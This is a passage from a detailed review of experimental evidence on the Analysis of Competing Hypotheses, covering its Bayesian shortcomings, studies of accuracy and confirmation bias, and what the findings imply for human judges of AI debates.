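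The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses also leaves "consistent" undefined, whereas Bayes's rule uses likelihood, which has a definition. Mandel and Tetlock list several possible meanings of "consistent", including how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and whether one strictly follows from the other. They suspect that most people just judge how well the evidence and the hypothesis seem to match. Psychologists call this shortcut the representativeness heuristic and blame it for several of the biases that structured techniques are supposed to remove.

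These readings can lead to different matrices. In the tribe exercise, 90% of Conda are under 40, so an analyst who asks how probable it is that a Conda is under 40 would rate the trait highly consistent. But only 39% of the region's people under 40 are Conda, so an analyst who asks how probable it is that someone under 40 is Conda might rate it neutral. An analyst who thinks of consistency as the absence of a logical contradiction would find nothing inconsistent, because every trait occurs in every tribe, and all four tribes would tie at zero.

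ACH also offers no guidance on overlapping evidence. Suppose two newspapers carry the same informant's story, which is four times as probable under A as under B. If the second paper copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the odds on A should go from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Treating the reports as independent gives 16 to 1, or 94%. In an ACH matrix, the copied story would get a second row and count twice against any hypothesis it contradicted. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that ACH users in an earlier experiment tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, and that this tendency was stronger when the redundancy was made more obvious.

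People who use Bayes's rule often make the same assumption too. The correct answers to the tribe exercise, for example, treat the traits as independent within each tribe. But Bayes's rule does show how to fix this, by asking how much more probable the second report is under A than under B, given the first.

The philosopher Nicholaos Jones raised a related objection in 2018, that the ranking of hypotheses can depend on how finely the analyst divides the evidence. Suppose A has one item against it, rated −2, and B has a different item against it, rated −1, so B ranks higher. If the item against B is a witness statement containing three details, and the analyst gives each detail its own row with a rating of −1, B falls to −3 and A ranks higher, though nobody has learned anything new. Jones thought ACH otherwise held up about as well as its rivals, but he saw no good rule for choosing how to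 divide the evidence. Under Bayes's rule the division makes no difference, as long as the likelihood ratio for each detail takes into account the details already entered.

### Heuer's case for the method

Heuer appealed to the scientific practice of testing a hypothesis by trying to refute it. He argued that evidence that fits one hypothesis, however much there is, may also fit another, but a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. He conceded that analysts could not fully apply the scientific method to intuitive judgments.

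Mandel and colleagues suspect that this misapplies the work of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white," which a single non-white swan would refute. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. An inspection that found nothing would make that claim less likely but wouldn't refute it, because the inspectors could have looked in the wrong place.

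The critics seem right about this, because Bayes's rule already allows for refutation. If an item is impossible under A, its likelihood ratio is zero, and no amount of supporting evidence can raise A's probability above zero. The prime-counting debate ends in a refutation of this kind, when the judge tests a single number. In a debate about a story or a policy, the evidence against an answer is usually weaker, so the evidence for it matters too.

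Heuer's other arguments are stronger and don't depend on the score. The matrix makes analysts spend time on hypotheses they would otherwise have neglected. It leaves an audit trail of what they considered and how they interpreted it. Analysts who disagree can compare their matrices and find the items they read differently. A reviewer of the Tangier debate, for instance, could have quickly seen whether the judge counted the highlighted quotation as evidence for one side.

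It is less clear how far the matrix restrains a biased analyst. Heuer tells analysts who disagree with their matrix that they must have left something out and should add it until the matrix reflects their best judgment. This is sensible advice for an honest analyst with an incomplete list, and it avoids the worst results of a bad formula. But an analyst attached to a first answer could follow the same advice and add rows until that answer won, leaving an audit trail that justifies a decision already made.

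Heuer also observed that people who use ACH commonly become less confident in their conclusions, which he thought might well reflect real uncertainty in the situation. Mandel and Tetlock object that training of this sort warns only against overconfidence, although some studies have found intelligence analysts underconfident. The human judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues were underconfident too, so a procedure that lowered their confidence further could worsen their calibration.

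Mandel and Tetlock's main complaint, which builds on an earlier critique by Chang and colleagues, concerns noise, meaning errors that vary unpredictably from one person or occasion to the next. Each vague instruction can lead two analysts, or the same analyst on different days, to proceed differently. A procedure could therefore reduce a shared bias and still make individual verdicts worse by adding noise. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for someone training an AI system on the verdicts, since systematic errors are a greater concern there than random ones, but it could be a poor one for someone who only wants the right answer to a single question.

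When colleagues suggested in 2010 that somebody should test ACH, Heuer replied that common sense was enough to show the value of assessing inconsistent evidence and of starting with several hypotheses. He wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not replicate exactly how intelligence agencies used the method. Both common-sense claims are plausible, but neither implies that analysts should ignore supporting evidence when they score the hypotheses.

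### Keeping the matrix and changing the score

Heuer's chapter already suggested that analysts could sometimes replace the pluses and minuses with numbers, each giving the probability of the item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. This gives "consistent" a definition, and dividing one cell by another in the same row gives a likelihood ratio. The analyst can then apply Bayes's rule by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio.

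A British Ministry of Defence handbook uses almost the same question but combines the answers badly. Dhami and colleagues report that analysts following it convert each probability into a score, from 0 for under 10% to 4 for over 75%, and add up the scores. Suppose two independent items have probabilities of 80% and 1% under hypothesis X, and of 20% each under hypothesis Y. X scores 4 + 0 = 4, while Y scores only 1 + 1 = 2 because the handbook gives one point for 10% to 25%. Yet the probability of seeing both items is 0.8% under X and 4% under Y, so the evidence favours Y by five to one. The handbook's method gives too little weight to strong evidence against a hypothesis, whereas ACH neglects supporting evidence.

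*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested ACH against a "factorized" form of Bayes's theorem, which splits the calculation into its parts. Other researchers have turned the ACH matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. For example, an arrow between two newspaper reports can show that one copied the other.

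These methods correct the arithmetic but require more from the user. For two hypotheses and five independent items, a judge working with odds needs five likelihood ratios and the prior odds. A network requires ten probabilities and a prior, plus two more probabilities for each arrow from one yes-or-no item to another. A debate judge would have to estimate these numbers.

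## Does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses make judgments more accurate?

Three experiments published between 2018 and 2020 compared the probabilities people gave with and without the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). None found that ACH made people more accurate. Two had correct answers to score against, while the third could only test whether people's probabilities agreed with one another. The evidence that ACH does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. In the best-documented experiment, most of the people working without ACH drew up their own tables, so it barely tested structured against unstructured reading.

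### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues gave the tribe exercise to 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. A random half had just taken a half-day course in ACH and worked through its eight steps on paper. The other half, who took the course afterwards, got blank paper and instructions to consider how likely each tribe was, name the most diagnostic items and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

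Everyone then gave a probability for each tribe. The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones (8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo). An analyst who answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would be off by 2, 5, 16 and 9 percentage points, which averages 8 points, or 0.08.

| Measure | ACH | Own method | p |
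|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.21 | .14 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | .13 |
| Rank correlation with the correct order (1 is perfect) | .29 | .24 | .78 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits | .68 | .17 | < .001 |

The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if ACH had no effect. The ACH group did slightly worse on the first two measures, but chance could easily explain both differences. Only the last row shows a clear effect, and it favours ACH.

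Neither group did well. The analysts' average error was lower than the 0.33 that random numbers would have given. But assigning 25% to each of the four tribes would have given an error of 0.135, and copying the tribes' population shares would have given 0.095.

The main problem was that the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to more than one. This accounted for 73% of the error in the ACH group and 50% in the control group. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to sum to one, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.01. The ACH group therefore judged the tribes' relative likelihoods about as well as the control group, and did worse mainly because its totals were too high.

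That makes the apparent harm less relevant to AI debates. A judge who gives a single confidence figure for one of two answers can't make this mistake, because the other answer's probability is taken to be whatever remains out of 1. The analysts nearly avoided the mistake when the researchers asked only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe. Their two probabilities summed to 0.95 with ACH and 0.98 without it.

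### Better ratings of the evidence, but no better answers

The researchers measured a trait's usefulness by how much it would help someone guess a person's tribe. With no information about a person from the region, the best guess is Dengo, the largest tribe, which is right 45% of the time. Learning whether the person was under 40 would raise that to 58.5% on average. Learning whether the person had a job would help very little, raising it only to 45.5%.

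The ACH group's ratings of the evidence tracked these differences well, while the control group's barely did. Heuer's matrix ought to produce this effect. Surprisingly, such a large gain in rating the evidence did not improve the final probabilities.

Mandel and colleagues speculate that the technique leads analysts to focus on the evidence at the expense of the hypotheses. Analysts rate each item of evidence by working across a row of the matrix, but to judge a hypothesis they must combine all the ratings in its column. The only method ACH offers for this is a crude sum of the negative ratings.

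The tribe exercise shows how crude the sum is. Suppose an analyst rates an item −2 against a tribe if only 10% of its members match the detainee on that trait, −1 if 25% do, and counts nothing against the tribe otherwise, which seems a sensible way to use the scale. Every tribe then gets two ratings of −2 and three of −1, so all four tie at −7, although the correct probabilities range from 8% to 46%.

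Under ACH, an analyst who realised that employment and wealth were nearly useless and deleted them would do somewhat better, but the scoring still couldn't separate the two leading tribes. The Conda and the Dengo would tie at −3, ahead of the Acanda and the Bango at −5.

The scale also leaves analysts to decide for themselves how bad a −2 is. In an example that Mandel and colleagues give, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against B. They all give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how readily they use −2:

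- The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A.
- The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and gets a tie.
- The third thinks nothing here is bad enough for a −2, gives B a total of −3 and prefers B.

These analysts agree about the evidence and reach three different conclusions.

Mandel and colleagues also found that control analysts who rated the traits better tended to give more accurate probabilities (a correlation of −.42 between rating quality and error), while in the ACH group the relationship was close to zero (−.10). They take this as a sign that ACH disconnects the evaluation of evidence from the evaluation of hypotheses, but they want the finding replicated first. That caution is right, because with 25 people in each group, two correlations could easily differ this much by chance. Nearly everyone in the ACH group also rated the traits fairly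 well, which left little variation in rating quality to correlate with accuracy.

### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami and colleagues read the written work from the same experiment to see what the analysts had actually done. Where the numbers in the table don't add up to 25, some analysts hadn't written enough for the researchers to tell what they did.

| What the analyst did | ACH | Own method |
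|---|---|---|
| Drew a matrix | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Listed all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched the earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
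| Chose the Conda as the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Most of the control group structured the task without prompting. Twenty of the 25 reorganised the data, 16 into a matrix and four into a list. Fourteen of the matrices had the layout that ACH prescribes, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Twenty analysts also devised a way to score the evidence. Eight added up the percentages for each tribe or did something similar, and 12 awarded points.

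Most of the ACH group ignored the rule that sets ACH apart. Nineteen of the 25 added up the evidence for each tribe as well as the evidence against it, as did most of the control group. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers also resisted using ACH, even after training and repeated instructions.

The experiment therefore compared a loose version of ACH with tables that participants devised themselves. It is still a fair test of whether teaching ACH to an agency's analysts improves their probability estimates, because real analysts will presumably depart from the method in the same ways. But it is a poor test of whether structure helps, because if drawing a table improved everyone's judgment, most of that improvement would have appeared in both groups and the comparison would have missed it.

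The result is also a poor test of the rule that critics of ACH attack most, which is to disregard supporting evidence. Only five people followed it, so it can't explain much of the group's performance. Neglect of the tribes' population shares was much more common in the ACH group and is a more likely explanation.

This control group received 48 percentages, for 12 traits in four tribes, and so had good reason to put them in a table. People who read three rounds of an AI debate in prose probably won't make one. A matrix would therefore change a debate judge's behaviour more than it changed the analysts', though that could make the verdicts better or worse.

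In the table, the ACH group was more likely to list every item of evidence (p = .034). This could help in a debate, where judges sometimes go wrong by missing a clear argument.

However, ACH did not make the analysts more consistent. Only one of the 25 who used it applied the ratings in the same way throughout, while four of the nine control analysts whose scoring the researchers could check did so. Four of the five consistent scorers chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 inconsistent ones. These numbers are very small, and careful people may be better at both scoring consistently and choosing correctly.

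Nine ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own revised matrices. Heuer left the final decision to the analyst, but such a mismatch makes the matrix less useful to a reviewer who wants to know why the analyst reached that conclusion.

The last row of the table, which records whether people picked the right answer, is the closest measure here to a debate verdict. The ACH group picked correctly 36% of the time and the control group 33%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With so few people, the true effect of ACH could plausibly be anything from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 29. Reading a debate raised accuracy by about 10 points in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. The ACH experiment could have missed an effect of that size in either direction.

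### Evidence that repeats itself

Karvetski and colleagues tested ACH against a method based on Bayes's rule by having people play the part of analysts and judge three hypotheses. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH made the participants' probabilities less coherent.

The failure of the Bayesian method shows that replacing the ACH score with a valid formula is not enough by itself, because the accuracy of the answer still depends on the numbers the user enters.

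Both methods also failed to help people handle correlated evidence. In this experiment, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated cues as independent, especially when the overlap was obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that when a row of the matrix looks just like the previous one, people copy the ratings, and both rows count.

Debates contain a lot of repetition. The honest debater in the Tangier debate, for example, kept returning to a single line. A judge would probably notice an identical quotation and give it only one row. The judge is less likely to notice when a debater makes one point in three different ways, and could then enter it three times. Nobody has tested whether judges do this with debate transcripts, but the experiment with correlated cues gives some reason to expect it.

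Karvetski and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of several people. The averages were less accurate after the participants used ACH than before, and the gap widened as more people were included. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors that people share. The widening gap suggests that ACH pushed people towards the same mistakes, rather than just making their answers more erratic.

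That would be bad news for anyone hoping to train an AI system on the verdicts. However, people gave the second set of probabilities later in the task, so tiredness could have contributed to the result.

### Evidence of uncertain quality

Defenders of ACH can object that intelligence analysts rarely receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave vaguer evidence to 227 Canadians with university degrees, recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a suspect who had painted graffiti was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check and two informants, and used the words and codes found in real intelligence reports.

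In one case, the background check found it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist. The first informant agreed but was coded F3, meaning that the informant's reliability cannot be judged and the claim is possibly true. The second informant called the suspect a gang member and was coded A1, meaning that the source is completely reliable and the claim completely credible.

These cases have no true answer, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. Instead they first asked each participant what probability the terms conveyed, and then used Bayes's rule to work out what those numbers implied. Take someone for whom "likely" means 75%, an F3 informant is right 55% of the time and an A1 informant 95% of the time:

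- The background check gives odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, that the suspect is a street artist.
- The F3 informant multiplies the odds by 55/45, which brings them to about 3.7 to 1.
- The A1 informant multiplies them by 5/95, which brings them to about 0.19 to 1.

By this person's own numbers, the probability that the suspect is a street artist is 16%, so an answer of 40% is off by 24 percentage points.

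Half the participants judged the cases in their own way. The rest used a form modelled on ACH software, which turned their ratings into scores and had them add up the inconsistency scores for each hypothesis. Unlike the British analysts, they couldn't depart from the scoring rule, although they could still disregard its result when they gave their probabilities. They also had much less training, with only one introductory slide and instructions along the way.

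ACH made no significant difference to how well people's probabilities matched those implied by their own numbers. Across both groups, participants favoured the hypothesis that their numbers implied only 65% of the time, and their probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average. When they had to recommend one answer, they picked the one they had just rated more probable 74% of the time. They were also far too cautious. Their numbers implied probabilities 33 points away from 50% on average, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away, even after the researchers adjusted each pair to sum to one.

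Even with only two hypotheses, people in this experiment assigned probabilities that summed to more than 1. The average sum was between 1.12 and 1.24, depending on the case. Using ACH did not cause this error or correct it.

The six cases formed three pairs, with the street artist and the gang member swapped within each pair. A consistent person would give mirror-image answers to the two cases in a pair. Participants' answers departed from this by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it. The difference is small and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .051), but it goes against the claim that a fixed procedure makes judgments more reliable.

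Participants also tended to give weight to worthless evidence when they filled in the matrices. If an informant is right only half the time, the informant's claim has a likelihood ratio of one, so both hypotheses should get the same rating. But participants tended to favour whichever hypothesis the informant had named. On average, a claim from a source they considered no better than a coin toss affected the ratings about 32% as much as a claim from a source they considered infallible, so three worthless informants could roughly cancel out one excellent one.

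People who don't use ACH may make the same error, but the control group filled in no matrices, so the two groups can't be compared on this point. Still, the matrix is meant to prevent this error, and it failed to do so.

Karvetski and Mandel suggest that a technique with many steps shifts attention from the problem to the procedure. If so, ACH would reduce accuracy most among good analysts and might improve it among poor ones. They didn't test this, but it would matter for debates about hidden stories, where the better judges already get nearly everything right.

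### Studies that favour the method

Some work does report gains. In a paper the Joint Military Intelligence College published in January 2000, Robert Folker compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). This doesn't necessarily contradict the later experiments, because most of the analysts in the 2018 control group drew up tables, and ACH has more room to help people who would otherwise work less methodically.

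A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues seem right to reject this conclusion. They point out that the published studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. Dhami and colleagues describe one of these studies, in which 27 junior engineers tried ACH and two other techniques. ACH did not consistently lead them to the best-supported hypothesis, and neither of the other techniques was designed for testing hypotheses.

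In a comparison that Kristan Wheaton described in 2014, the group that didn't use ACH gave the most accurate answers, which is the opposite of Folker's result. Mandel and colleagues mention the comparison but don't rely on it, because Wheaton gave too little information to interpret the result.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

In the tribe experiment, the error was 0.04 higher with ACH (the rounded averages in the table differ by 0.05), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.11. The data are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a substantial deterioration, so a large improvement in the probabilities is unlikely, at least on this exercise. The researchers had 25 analysts in each group and would have needed about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed.

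Mandel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that ACH can impair intelligence assessments. They calculate a 62% chance that a randomly chosen ACH user would be less accurate than a randomly chosen control analyst. But this figure comes from the same difference that was not statistically significant, so it is just as uncertain. The evidence that ACH makes judgments less coherent is somewhat better. ACH users were less coherent in the tribe experiment, though not significantly, and in the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, but not among the 227 Canadians.

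The artificial tasks are a more serious limitation. Mandel and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with neat problems, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with messy ones. This is only partly convincing, because the neat problems made some of ACH's steps unnecessary. The analysts didn't have to think of hypotheses, since the exercise supplied all four. This omission matters little for debates, where the judge is also given the possible answers.

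A more important limitation is that nobody in these exercises favoured a hypothesis beforehand. An analyst who has never heard of the Conda has no first impression to defend, but many debate judges do. The experiments on accuracy therefore hardly test whether ACH solves the problem Heuer designed it for, which is analysts' attachment to their first impressions.

All four papers on the three experiments also share an author, David Mandel, who is a prominent critic of structured techniques. He is not an author of three later studies of ACH, though his co-authors Dhami and Belton led one of them. Separate teams ran the other two, mainly to study bias. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, studied 191 law students reasoning about a criminal case. Otzipka and Volbert, in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness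 testimony*, asked 159 people playing expert witnesses to assess a child's credibility, and looked at whether ACH kept them from siding with whoever had hired them. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, examined whether the way ACH lays out information has any effect of its own, a question the homemade matrices had raised.

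## Does the method reduce confirmation bias and order effects?

Heuer designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to loosen people's attachment to their first explanation, and it could do that without making their probability estimates more accurate. Several studies have tested whether ACH reduces this bias, but only one reported a large reduction, in a subgroup of twelve people.

The studies are hard to compare because "confirmation bias" covers several habits. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) traces the idea to a 1960 publication by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a typical version of his task, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" tends to propose 1-3-5, which fits that guess. Proposing 1-2-3 would be more useful. The real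 rule is any three ascending numbers, so 1-2-3 also obeys it and would show that the guess was too narrow.

Wason's task tests which evidence people look for. A debate judge mostly reads evidence that somebody else chose, so it matters more whether the judge weighs it fairly and whether its order affects the verdict. Under Bayes's rule, order makes no difference. If one item multiplies the odds by four and another, independent item halves them, the odds end up doubled whichever comes first. But people often give too much weight to what they read early (a primacy effect) or late (a recency effect). Primacy is hard to distinguish from confirmation bias, because someone who discounts late evidence may be defending an opinion formed early.

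### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, tested ACH on 24 employees of a large research company. The case was the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause, and the participants considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or someone had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations.

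A random half of the participants took a tutorial on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). As they read, they filled in a matrix, rating each item of evidence against each explanation from −2 to +2. The other half just read the evidence, then filled in the same matrix.

To test for an order effect, Cheikes and colleagues arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage and the later rounds counted against both. By the researchers' ratings, friction had the best record by the end. Average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points with ACH and fell from 30 to about 29 without it, but chance could explain the difference. Both groups still put ramming first. The researchers regard this as weak evidence of an order effect, because participants often disagreed with the researchers' ratings, and someone who found the friction evidence unconvincing had no reason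 to switch to it.

They measured confirmation bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. If prior belief had no influence on the ratings, the correlation should be about zero. It was .28 with ACH and .36 without, a difference too small to mean much.

People rarely mistook contrary evidence for support. Only 14 of 984 ratings pointed in the opposite direction to the researchers' own. The bias was mostly in the weighting. An item that helped a person's favoured hypothesis might get +2, while a comparable item that helped a rival got +1 or 0. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an engineer who knows how static electricity builds up might favour the friction hypothesis from the start and have good reason to find the later evidence for it convincing.

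Half of the participants happened to have worked as intelligence analysts. When the researchers separated them from the rest, the correlations looked very different:

| | ACH | Reading only |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | .19 (7 people) | .77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | .30 (5 people) | .18 (7 people) |

ACH seems to have removed most of the bias among people without experience in analysis (p < .001). It did not reduce bias among experienced analysts, who had less to begin with. If the first result is real, it is encouraging for AI debates, where the judges usually aren't trained analysts.

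But the .77 comes from five people, who each supplied nine observations. The significance test treats all 45 observations as independent, although ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers also had not planned to compare the two kinds of participant.

The timing of the ratings is another problem. The ACH group rated the evidence as it arrived, while the others rated it only after reading everything, when their final opinion could have affected the ratings. Cheikes and colleagues looked for signs of this among the experienced analysts and found none, but the large effect was among the inexperienced analysts.

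ACH also changed how people treated evidence that the researchers considered irrelevant to an explanation. When people without ACH mistook such evidence for support or contradiction, they saw support in 61 of 78 cases. With ACH, they saw support in 53 of 101. The errors were therefore more evenly split between the two with ACH, though no less common. People without ACH tended to see support even for explanations they didn't favour, so this was a general tendency to see support rather than a bias towards the explanation they favoured.

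### A case modelled on Iraq's weapons

In 2019, Martha Whitesmith published an experiment on order effects and confirmation bias. She tested the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH had no statistically significant effect on the proportion of people who showed either problem. But the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. It had a 78% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations and a 45% chance of detecting one of 0.5.

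The possibility that someone was being deceptive had the strongest influence on whether participants believed a piece of information. In this version of ACH, participants rated credibility without guidance, and their ratings did not count toward the final score. That would be a serious gap in a debate, where one side is arguing for a false answer.

Whitesmith also reviewed earlier research on order effects, in the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects*. She found no compelling reason to think these effects work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. They probably depend on the amount of information, whether people rely on memory, and whether they have to answer for their judgments. A debate judge can usually scroll back through the transcript, so a matrix may be less useful as a memory aid to the judge than to an analyst whose reports arrive over several months.

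### When there is little bias to remove

Maegherman and colleagues measured how people search for evidence. They gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and a list of 24 questions, half about incriminating information and half about exonerating information. Each student could ask six. The researchers expected students to favour the incriminating questions unless they had learned about ACH.

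Students favoured the exonerating questions whether or not they used ACH. They also rated the exonerating evidence as more important, and they thought the suspect less likely to be guilty after seeing the answers. ACH made no difference to their estimates of guilt.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether ACH would help people who are biased, because the students appeared to have no bias for it to remove. The comparison group had read general information about cognitive bias, which might have been enough to make them guard against it. It is also debatable whether the students were unbiased. Someone with no leaning would presumably choose about three questions of each kind, so both groups may have leaned towards innocence.

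Only about a third of the students in the ACH group reported using the matrix, and those who did rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100 on average. The study therefore mainly tests the effect of telling people about ACH, which is still useful if a debate judge would receive a short tutorial and no supervision.

The tribe experiment gave mixed results on bias. In their 2019 analysis of the written work, Dhami and colleagues looked for five signs of confirmation bias, and ACH made no clear difference to three of them:

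- Nearly everyone in both groups considered all four tribes.
- Few people chose a tribe by adding up only the supporting evidence (1 of 25 with ACH and 4 of 20 without).
- When ACH users listed future observations that might bear on their conclusion, 22 would have confirmed it and 19 would have contradicted it.

The ACH group did better on the other two. They were more likely to mark evidence as inconsistent with a tribe, rather than just less consistent, and more likely to consider how diagnostic it was (20 of 25, against 8 of 25). But ACH tells people to do both, and following some of its instructions doesn't mean the analysts became more willing to give up a favourite hypothesis.

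Working on a matrix together does not get rid of confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Convertino and others, in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative form of ACH. The evidence favoured one hypothesis at first and then evened out. All the groups showed some bias towards the early favourite, and the bias was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so we can't tell whether the bias would have been worse without it.

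### Turning the matrix on its side

Because of the homemade matrices, the tribe experiment didn't show whether a matrix helps. In 2024, Dhami and colleagues tested the layout separately from the rest of the technique. They gave 161 people at a British university, mostly students, two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence. Each item consisted only of a name, such as "evidence from source 1", and a label showing how consistent it was with each hypothesis.

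One group saw the usual ACH matrix, with a column for each hypothesis. Another saw the same matrix with a row for each hypothesis. The third read the same labels in paragraphs, one for each hypothesis.

The researchers chose the labels so that people's answers would reveal how they had counted. If "highly consistent" and "highly inconsistent" are worth two points and the milder labels one, the totals are:

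| | Points for | Points against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Hypothesis B | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Hypothesis A looks stronger than B only if you ignore the evidence against A. Heuer's rule favours B, as does weighing the evidence for and against each hypothesis. A was therefore the wrong answer, but 62% of people given the usual ACH matrix chose it, compared with 67% of those given text and 39% of those given the matrix turned on its side.

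The usual matrix was therefore not clearly better than text. Swapping its rows and columns reduced the error by 23 percentage points, but each group had only about 50 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 41 points.

Dhami and colleagues suggest that a row for each hypothesis lets people assess one hypothesis at a time, and that eyes move more easily from side to side than up and down. This can't be the full explanation, because the paragraphs also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and ran from side to side, yet they produced the most errors. Perhaps people need both the grouping and the compactness of a table, but the experiment didn't test that.

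On average, people who chose A rated supporting evidence only slightly more useful than contrary evidence (5.6 against 5.1 out of 10), so it also seems too strong to say that they all relied solely on supporting evidence.

Another task in the same study suggests that a matrix, in either orientation, is easier to read correctly than text. A had 9 points for it and 4 against, while B had 6 for it and 7 against, so every sensible way of counting favoured A. Yet 35% of the people who read text chose B, compared with 18% of those who had the usual matrix and 15% of those who had it with its rows and columns swapped. The researchers excluded everyone who chose B from the next step, which tested whether participants would change their minds on learning that much of A's support had low credibility. About three quarters of those who remained did so, regardless of layout.

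These participants all received ready-made ratings. A debate judge would have to find the evidence in the transcript and rate it, and could make mistakes at either stage. Working through the evidence one item at a time, as Heuer advised, may still be the best way to fill in a matrix, which the judge could then turn on its side to read.

### Do analysts need the cure?

Dhami and colleagues then gave similar tasks to 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets, all with the usual ACH layout. Each person's answers to two tasks, taken together, showed how they counted the evidence. The answers of 66% fitted a strategy of weighing evidence for and against a hypothesis, while 19% seemed to count only the evidence for it and 15% only the evidence against it. The researchers argue that most analysts therefore don't have the bias that ACH is supposed to correct.

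On the task where A wins only on support, 19% of the Dutch group chose A, compared with 62% of the British university group, who saw the same matrix. This gap is larger than the effect of turning the matrix on its side. The two groups differed in many ways, including age and scores on a short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers (2.3 out of 3 for the Dutch group and 0.5 for the British one). Still, the gap suggests that the choice of judges may matter more than the layout of the matrix.

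The nine people who counted only contrary evidence, as Heuer recommends, did badly when the researchers added credibility ratings. Only three changed their answer, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides. But the task was unfair to Heuer's rule, so this result doesn't count strongly against it. If evidence of low, medium and high credibility is worth one, two and three times its usual points, the evidence against each hypothesis totals 10 points. Someone who counted only that evidence would see a tie and have no reason to switch.

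The Dutch results also concern only one form of confirmation bias. The hypotheses were unlabelled, so participants didn't start out attached to one, and they saw all the evidence at once. Professionals do show bias when they commit to an answer and then receive more evidence. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which pairs of US Army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. New evidence supported the two likeliest routes equally, yet the analysts tended to grow more confident in their first choice and gave more weight to the evidence that confirmed it. The experienced analysts in the Iowa experiment also showed some bias, though about half as much as the others. Debate judges who begin with an opinion are in a similar position, so they may still need help despite the Dutch results.

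### The dispute over Coulthart's review

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called his technique (ACH) a "proven process" long before there was much evidence for it. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, later reviewed research on twelve structured techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view.

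Mandel and colleagues criticised the quality of the studies behind Coulthart's favourable 2017 review and called the findings "at best equivocal". Their example was the Iowa experiment, republished by its researchers in 2008, which found that ACH benefited only people who were not analysts. Cheikes and colleagues had themselves concluded that ACH, in its current form, was not a robust way to reduce confirmation bias. They also described the results of Robert Folker's experiment, which others have cited in favour of ACH, as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to only one of two problems.

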